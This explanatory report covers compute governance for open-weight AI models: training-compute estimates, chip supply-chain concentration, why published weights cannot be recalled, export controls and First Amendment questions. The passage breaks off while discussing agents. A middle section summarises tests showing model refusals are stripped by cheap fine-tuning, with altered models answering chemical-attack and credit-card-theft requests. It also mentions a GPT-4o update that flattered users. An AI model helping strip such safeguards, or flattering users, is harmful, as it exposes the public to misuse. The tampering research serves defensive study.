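# Regulating large AI computing clusters and their electricity when open-weight models cannot be controlled as software

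## How AI models depend on chips and electricity

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that developers need to build and run it. "Compute" is short for computing power. Governments already do this in several ways. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the United States, Britain and the European Union pay for public computing centers, and the EU requires developers to notify it of very large training projects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

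Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make that case more pressing. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. A developer who releases an open-weight model gives up that control over every downloaded copy. A government that cannot control the software may still be able to control some of the physical chips, buildings and power lines that models depend on.

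### From a training run to a file

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, software runs text through the network in fragments called tokens, measures how far the network's prediction of the next token was from the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

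*GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes each stage of training GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The team first pre-trained the model on about 27 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on code and reasoning. A middle stage then extended the length of text it can handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Together these stages used 28.5 trillion tokens. In post-training, the team trained the model on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success.

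Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training. For example, when the GLM-5 team converted the nearly finished base model to a method of processing long texts that uses less compute, the main part of the retraining took 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's total training tokens. Distillation, a related technique, trains one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the model presented in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its engineers trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them.

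Training produces a file of weights. At one byte per weight, GLM-5's file is about 744 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it is called inference. The computer passes a question through the fixed weights and produces an answer token by token. The hardware can differ from the kind used for training. The GLM-5 team adapted the model to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend.

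### How much computing a model takes

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run. The European Commission (2025) gives the usual approximation in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Running the token forward through the network takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to correct the weights takes about twice as many, or four.

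The Commission offers the formula for dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. GLM-5 has a different design, a "mixture of experts", which uses only 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for any one token. The sensible figure for the number of parameters is therefore 40 billion:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 744 billion weights in the formula would give 1.3 × 10²⁶, a result almost nineteen times as large. Whether to count all weights or only active ones matters because some laws impose duties on models whose training computation exceeds a set total. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, counting only active weights gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴.

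A second formula in the Commission's annex calculates training compute from the hardware used. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The annex assumes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50 percent of it. On those assumptions, a single H100 would need about 440 years to train GLM-5. Around 1,800 could do it in 90 days, and around 5,300 in 30 days. Developers therefore train on a cluster, which is many AI chips linked to work on one task.

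These estimates cover one run under favorable conditions and leave out reinforcement learning and the extra computation needed for long texts. The Commission also lets developers exclude exploratory research from their count, although it needs chips too. A developer who wants to produce a model like GLM-5 therefore probably needs a larger cluster than estimated here.

The developers of Solar Open, a smaller model, worked in the opposite direction. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), they had 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months. They concluded that a model with about 100 billion weights, 10 billion of them active, was feasible within those limits. The size of their cluster determined the size of their model, and compute governance relies on this dependence.

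Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active weight for each token. For GLM-5 that is some 80 billion FLOP per token, which is negligible next to training. Once all the copies in the world have processed about 86 trillion tokens, though, they have used as much compute as the training run did. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2021 by Google, Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 60 to 90 percent of their machine-learning work, depending on the company and the measure.

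### From chip design to the grid

A few firms control several steps in the production of AI chips. Nvidia dominates design, with over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, according to Sastry and colleagues. It orders its chips from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

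The processor needs fast memory beside it to handle large models. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially all of this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. Packaging used to be a routine finishing job, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that in current AI chips it affects speed, power use and yield, the share of units that work. TSMC leads in advanced packaging as well, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

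Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then build the chips into servers. Data-center operators install the servers, link them with fast networks, cool them and connect the building to the electricity grid. Some AI developers own their data centers, but most rent chips from a cloud provider. The largest cloud providers outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

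| Step | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The most concentrated steps in the chip supply chain are mainly in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and most governments can influence them only through export controls or agreements with other states. Data centers, the companies that rent out the chips inside them, and the grid connections that feed them are less concentrated, and a government is more likely to have these on its own territory. Electricity is a constraint on this part of the chain. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and Akimitsu describes a grid that cannot connect new supply quickly.

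The concentration of chip manufacturing is not permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls would lose leverage if manufacturing spread to more firms and countries. China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. The work on GLM-5 shows that at least one strong open-weight model can run on Chinese hardware, but it does not establish where the team trained the model.

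### Four properties of compute, and of a weights file

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Most later proposals build on their version of the argument, though they credit T. Hwang with an early treatment of the subject in 2018. Each of the four properties applies differently to a weights file that its developer has published.

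Large clusters are detectable because of the electricity and space they use. The 2024 paper considers installations with tens of thousands of chips, which draw dozens of megawatts, occupy buildings the size of several football fields and need permits. It also acknowledges that an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite image of a data center does not reveal which models run there. The 1,800 H100 chips estimated for GLM-5 would be much less conspicuous, drawing a little over 2 megawatts before cooling. Even so, a weights file is much harder to find than a cluster. From the outside, a copy on a private drive looks like any other data, and a single copy runs on so little hardware that an authority would struggle to tell which computers are running it.

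A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and two users cannot have the same computing capacity at the same time. Even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the operator notices. Copying a file, by contrast, costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the previous holder, and the copies remain even if the developer deletes the original. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

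Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, and a legislator can write a number into a rule. The number is a limited guide to what a model can do, because methods improve. DeepSeek reports that for texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor. A more basic difficulty with a published model is that nobody can count the copies or the work that people do with them, even though anyone can measure the file and estimate the compute that went into it.

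A regulator who wants to track new AI chips can start with a handful of factories, but anyone who downloads a published model can pass it on.

The paper rates trained models more favorably than this comparison does, scoring them low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on supply-chain concentration. The medium and high ratings are reasonable for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers, since few organizations can produce such a model and the developer can guard it, but publishing the model removes the basis for both ratings.

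The argument has held up better than its numbers. In March 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield) counted three or four existing models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, all of them leading systems of the day. By the formula above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, comes within a few percent of that mark. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) had several authors who worked at OpenAI, a company with an obvious stake in how governments regulate AI, and the paper calls suspicion on this score healthy. Outsiders can check the four properties, which are mostly matters of physics and market structure.

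### What a government would do with this

Sastry and colleagues divide the regulatory uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who has large amounts of compute and, as far as possible, what they do with it. A government could keep a register of AI chips or require cloud providers to report very large jobs. Allocation means influencing who gets compute. Examples include public computing centers that expand universities' access and export controls that deny access.

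Enforcement is the ability to act when someone breaks a rule. The simplest form is for a cloud provider to cut off a customer. More ambitious ideas include chips that can form fast connections with only a limited number of others, so that nobody could assemble them into a large cluster, and a digital lock that lets a risky training run start only when several parties agree. In 2024 no such chips existed, and the lock was a speculative idea.

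All of these measures apply to large quantities of hardware. Sastry and colleagues concede that the measures are less effective against small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available, because one user can run a great deal of inference with far less compute than training required.

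## Why published weights cannot be recalled or policed

A government usually regulates a hosted model through its provider. It can order the provider to withdraw the model, correct a fault, refuse certain users or record how people use it, and it can require the provider to get a license before offering the model. All of these measures depend on the provider's control of the model, which the provider loses once it publishes the weights.

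### Two models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the American company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department did this by requiring an export license for the models, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A US official confirmed the letter, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig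 described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the example it had reviewed was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The order took effect almost at once, and by the next day no customer could use either model.

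That same day, June 13, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5) opened its new model GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. On June 16 it published the weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The file takes up 1.51 terabytes and holds 753 billion weights. In the model card, the description published with the model, Z.ai promises "no regional limits", as SemiAnalysis notes. By June 17 Willison could choose among nine companies offering the model through a single service. Almost all of them charged $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

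GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 on one public comparison of web-programming skill. That ranking is not evidence that GLM-5.2 could find software vulnerabilities as well as Fable 5, the capability at issue in the order. But if the Commerce Department had discovered an equally worrying fault in GLM-5.2 on June 17, it could have put pressure on any American companies among the nine hosts. Neither the department nor Z.ai could have done anything about the people who had already downloaded the file.

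### The instruments after publication

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI could delete the file from its own page, which would make it harder for casual users to find a copy, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies that exist. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise concludes that nobody can recall a released model, and that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks this creates.

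The provider of a hosted model can fix a fault for every user by updating the copy on its servers. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected file, but each user has to choose to install it. By then the flaw may be in many products, because developers build on a small number of popular open models, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old file. Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, acknowledges this loss of control in the framework, which its staff wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

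The June order relied on refusing users. Providers often base a refusal on a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is and who owns or controls that customer. A company that hosts an open model for others can make the same check, but a customer it refuses can download the weights instead. A government could try to restrict downloads, but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access. It adds that these controls would do little about domestic misuse.

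Developers also lose records of how a model is used once its weights are published. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and shut down attacks. People who run a model on their own hardware need not send data to anyone, so the developer may never learn of misuse. An investigator who finds the results, such as a fraudulent message or a fake video, will struggle to trace them to a source. Some providers of hosted models add hidden marks to their models' output, but Tse and colleagues explain that users of an open model can leave these out or remove them.

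Under a license requirement, a government can refuse permission or attach conditions before a model's weights are released, but canceling the license afterward would not remove any copies. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should apply stricter limits when they publish weights than when they offer a hosted service, because monitoring and restricted access can reduce some of the risk of a hosted model.

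Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which the developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish. Limited access comes first because the developer can still publish the weights later but can never recall them afterward. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 after three days of access for paying subscribers, which is not long enough to learn much.

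### Safeguards inside the weights

Providers protect hosted models by running filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and by training the model itself to refuse. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the filters. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so every copy starts with them.

In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how easily users could remove these refusals from open models by Meta and Google. The Irish Times published the FT's account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The FT removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about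 a chemical attack, produced code for stealing credit card information and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

The tool's creator told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and download counts are not a reliable measure of how many people use a model or what they use it for. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The FT's test established that the altered models complied, but not whether their answers were correct or more useful than what a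 search engine would find.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested tampering more systematically, using 21 open models and nine forms of attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher marks to answers that complied, were specific and sounded convincing. It counted only results where the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. These models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests on two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, produced scores of up to 0.88 and 0.93.

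Researchers have proposed many ways to make a model's refusals hard to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model's abilities intact. They also tested a protected model that other researchers had released. It gave somewhat less harmful answers after the worst attack, but it scored about 0.18 on a test of general ability, against 0.45 for the unprotected version.

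Some defenses did help against a deliberately weakened attack, and in one case the harmfulness score after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07. So they may stop a careless user even if they fail against a determined one. Developers have tended to overrate their defenses. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers found that the best methods held for only several hundred.

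A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats, using software that flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents, while a gentler version used a second program to keep harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the targeted biology and performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

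In terms of compute, even this is a low barrier. The formula from the previous section gives the cost of fine-tuning such a model on 300 million tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single H100 could do this in about seven hours, based on the European Commission's assumptions about its speed. The original training took about 1,800 times as much computation. The attacker also needs suitable texts and some skill. A regulator who watches large clusters could not detect the job.

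Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplied information, every defense they tested failed.

Other work on filtering has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. They interpret the evidence as showing that filtering works when developers remove data on an entire scientific field, but fails with simpler tendencies such as toxicity or with niche topics. Researchers also do not know whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, which draws on much the same knowledge.

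In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described protective techniques for open models as immature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that data filtering shows promise against tampering. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* still called robust protection of open-weight models unsolved, but rated strict filtering the most tamper-resistant method so far.

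### Whom the law can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Under other kinds of law, too, a government has to find a person or company within its jurisdiction that can still reduce those risks.

A domestic developer is the most obvious party to regulate, as long as the government acts before release. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models but relaxes some of them for open models. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source license need not prepare the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary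 of its training data.

This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a status that the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fall below this threshold by the estimates in the previous section, but the Commission can also designate models below it.

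The Act also allows the Commission to request that a provider withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open model could comply by deleting its own files, but the copies others have downloaded would remain. Most people who alter the model afterward don't take on the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

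The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026 and also drew up a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of October 13, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not confirm which models it covered or whether it exempted American open-weight models.

Tech Policy Press argues that open models should not be exempt because their ordinary use poses significant and foreseeable risks, just as that of closed models does. The argument is stronger because published weights cannot be recalled. If reviewers miss a danger in a hosted model, the government can still act later, as it did on June 12, but for an open model the review before release may be its only chance.

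Z.ai is a Chinese company, and an American review would not bind it in any case. The US government has more power over the sites and companies that distribute Chinese models in the United States. It could order a site to take down a file, but other users could post it elsewhere. The sites mostly set their own rules. GitHub, which hosts the tool the FT used, told the newspaper that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers. Lawfare, a journal of national security law, describes a debate over whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table".

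Governments can also regulate companies that sell access to an open model or build one into a product, because these companies have customers and assets and can be fined. A government that did not want to forbid Chinese models could require these companies to disclose which model they use. Customers could then decide whether to use the product, and officials would learn how much of the economy depends on foreign models. The rule would reveal little about criminals or private users, who have no reason to report anything.

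### The First Amendment and the encryption precedent

An American law requiring a license to publish weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

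American courts have defined such protections in other fields. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act quickly, must go to court to sustain a ban and bears the burden of proof. By Anthropic's account, the June letter was very different and gave no specifics of the government's concern, though that order dealt with access to a hosted service, not publication. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

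The closest precedent is encryption software. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and programmers needed a license to post it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court never decided the question.

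Supporters of open release can argue that weights, like source code, are information that researchers publish for other researchers to study. The comparison is imperfect because courts protected source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas, and nobody can read 753 billion numbers that way. Courts have also allowed governments to regulate what code does, even when they accept that it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

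Export rules have remained lenient toward published material. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of certain advanced models, but the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Another difference between encryption and AI matters more for compute governance than the constitutional question does. A competent programmer could write a working version of RSA from a published description, so suppressing a particular copy achieved little, whereas a programmer with a full description of GLM-5 would still need a cluster to train it. Governments are no more likely to suppress published weights than they were to suppress encryption, but they may have some influence over who can produce the next model.

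### The case for open release

The US dispute over open models escalated in July 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, administration officials had suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions.

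Defenders of open release say it improves security. A company or public body can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on its own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. The International Center for Law & Economics wants governments to preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 also allowed independent researchers to do safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

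The security argument is also supported by what happened in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models at a day's notice or less. A hospital or electricity company running its own copy of GLM-5.2 could not lose access that way. Its access is reliable because the weights cannot be recalled, so no regulation can make the weights recallable and preserve that reliability.

One argument for open models is that they increase competition by lowering barriers to entry and keeping a few companies from dominating the market. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, disagrees. He wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, and that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

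Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to Ball that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers keep paying for the most advanced models. If customers switch, it argues, they have decided that those models are not worth the extra price. Ball therefore cannot, in its view, claim both that the best models' lead is valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

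This reply is incomplete because a lead can be very valuable and still too short to pay for itself if an open model matches the leader within months. How much open models deter investment is an empirical question. The participants have interests in the answer, since OpenAI mainly sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, because most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build a frontier model and would build on Chinese open models instead. An article in Lawfare makes the broader argument that denying rivals access to AI does not keep the United States ahead.

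Tech Policy Press accepts much of this. It agrees with the letter's signatories that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt developers from duties to reduce risk. That position is easier to defend than a ban or a general exemption because the duties would apply before release, while the developer still has control. The duties would not reach models already published or foreign developers who ignore them.

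Once a model's weights are published, hardware remains a possible point of control. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and technical expertise, so they expect the danger of deliberate misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

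## Which uses of open models still need a large cluster

The hardware someone needs after downloading an open model depends on what they want to do with it. The table sorts six activities by the hardware they require for a model with about a trillion weights. The rule considered here applies only to clusters of several hundred chips or more.

| Activity | Hardware needed | Does the rule reach it? |
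|---|---|---|
| Running one copy | A desktop with at least 256 GB of memory, or one server with eight chips | No |
| Fine-tuning | From one server to about 120 chips | Rarely |
| Distillation into an existing model | A few servers and access to a stronger model | Only through the training of the stronger model |
| Serving thousands of users or agents | Hundreds of chips, possibly in separate places | Yes, if it counts all the chips one customer controls |
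| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Hundreds to thousands of chips | Mostly |
| Training a new frontier model | Thousands of chips or more | Yes |

### Running one copy

The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 29, 2026, three weeks after offering a preview (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 52 billion of them for each token, according to Mistral (2026), though some accounts of the preview gave 49 billion. Like GLM-5, it is a mixture of experts, with 128 specialized subnetworks. Each token passes through four of them and one that all tokens share. The four change from token to token, so the computer has to keep all 128 in memory.

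At one byte per weight, the model takes 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1.128 terabytes. The model fits, but it leaves very little memory for the text the server is processing, which takes more memory as conversations get longer and more numerous. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model locally, lists an 8-bit file of 1,115 gigabytes and recommends having 1.2 terabytes available.

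Compression reduces the hardware needed to run Mistral Large 4. Mistral's 4-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Unsloth offers compressed versions as small as 233 gigabytes, which should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Hugging Face staff ran the model on a single Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens per second.

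Compression also makes the model less accurate. Unsloth reported that its 4-bit version had the same most likely next token as the original 97.8 percent of the time, and its smallest version 90.6 percent. Unsloth was testing its own product, and agreement on single tokens is a poor guide to performance on long tasks, where one wrong step can make the later ones wrong.

Other open models need more or less hardware than this, and larger models are not reliably more capable. At one byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would fill about 20 H200 chips, while the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3-Flash fit on three. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on a general index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 44 for Kimi K3 and 38 for the preview of Large 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models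 in independent tests*. To prevent people from running single copies, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as far as three or eight chips, which would cover a great many ordinary businesses and university departments.

### Fine-tuning

Training a model takes more memory than running it. In a common setup, the software keeps about 16 bytes for each weight, because it stores the weight, the correction it is calculating and averages of past corrections. For Large 4 this comes to 16.8 terabytes, the memory of about 120 H200 chips. Another method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. Mistral recommends an 8-bit version of the previous model, Large 3, to people who plan to fine-tune it, and that version runs on one server with eight H200 chips.

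The amount of computation is small as well. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, hostile fine-tuning used up to 300 million tokens. For Large 4, the same number of tokens would require:

6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Eight H100 chips could do this in about seven hours, on the European Commission's assumptions about the chip. Removing only a model's refusals takes even less computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough and the training cost less than 20 cents. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that figure applies only to unaltered copies.

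Some companies do much more extensive training on top of an open model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A rule on large clusters might cover such a project if it were large enough, but it would miss nearly all fine-tuning for ordinary or criminal purposes.

### Distillation, and the accusations against Chinese developers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The answers contain worked solutions to problems the developer has chosen, so the student can learn them without the many failed attempts that make reinforcement learning take so much computing. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the developer can also record the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which gives the student more to learn from than the text alone. Providers of hosted models usually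 return little more than the text.

Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens of answers from Large 4. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, they would cost $21,000. Training a student with 40 billion active weights on them would take:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 1/2,800 of the compute used to train GLM-5. Eight H100 chips can do that much arithmetic in a week, although a student as large as GLM-5 might need more chips for their memory. The calculation assumes that the developer already has a capable student. Distillation saves much of the compute that later training stages and experiments would otherwise need, but someone must first train the student's base model and the teacher.

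A rule on large clusters would therefore miss most distillation projects, but it could affect which models are available to distill. A company that hosts a teacher model can also refuse customers who seem to be collecting its answers for training, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

In 2026, US officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American hosted models without permission. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if they were found guilty of theft through distillation. The FBI has also accused Alibaba, which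 develops the Qwen models, of copying Anthropic's technology.

These are accusations, and a Reuters story in the Straits Times reports that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing any Chinese AI company. Proving them would require connecting the accounts that queried an American model to a particular developer and showing that the developer trained on the answers. An American company could find some of this evidence in its own records. It would be much harder to establish how much of the model's ability came from distillation, because a developer that collected millions of answers may also have trained extensively in other ways.

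The developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 each report training on tens of trillions of tokens. Even if some of those tokens came from American models, both developers still needed a large training run. American officials who believe the accusations of distillation therefore still have a reason to care about Chinese clusters, and they can also ask American providers to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

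### Serving many users or agents

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps, for example by searching files, running commands and reading the results. One server can run many agents at once because it processes their tokens together. Estimating how many Large 4 agents a server could support requires knowing how many tokens per second the server generates when running that model. The best available figures come from tests of other models.

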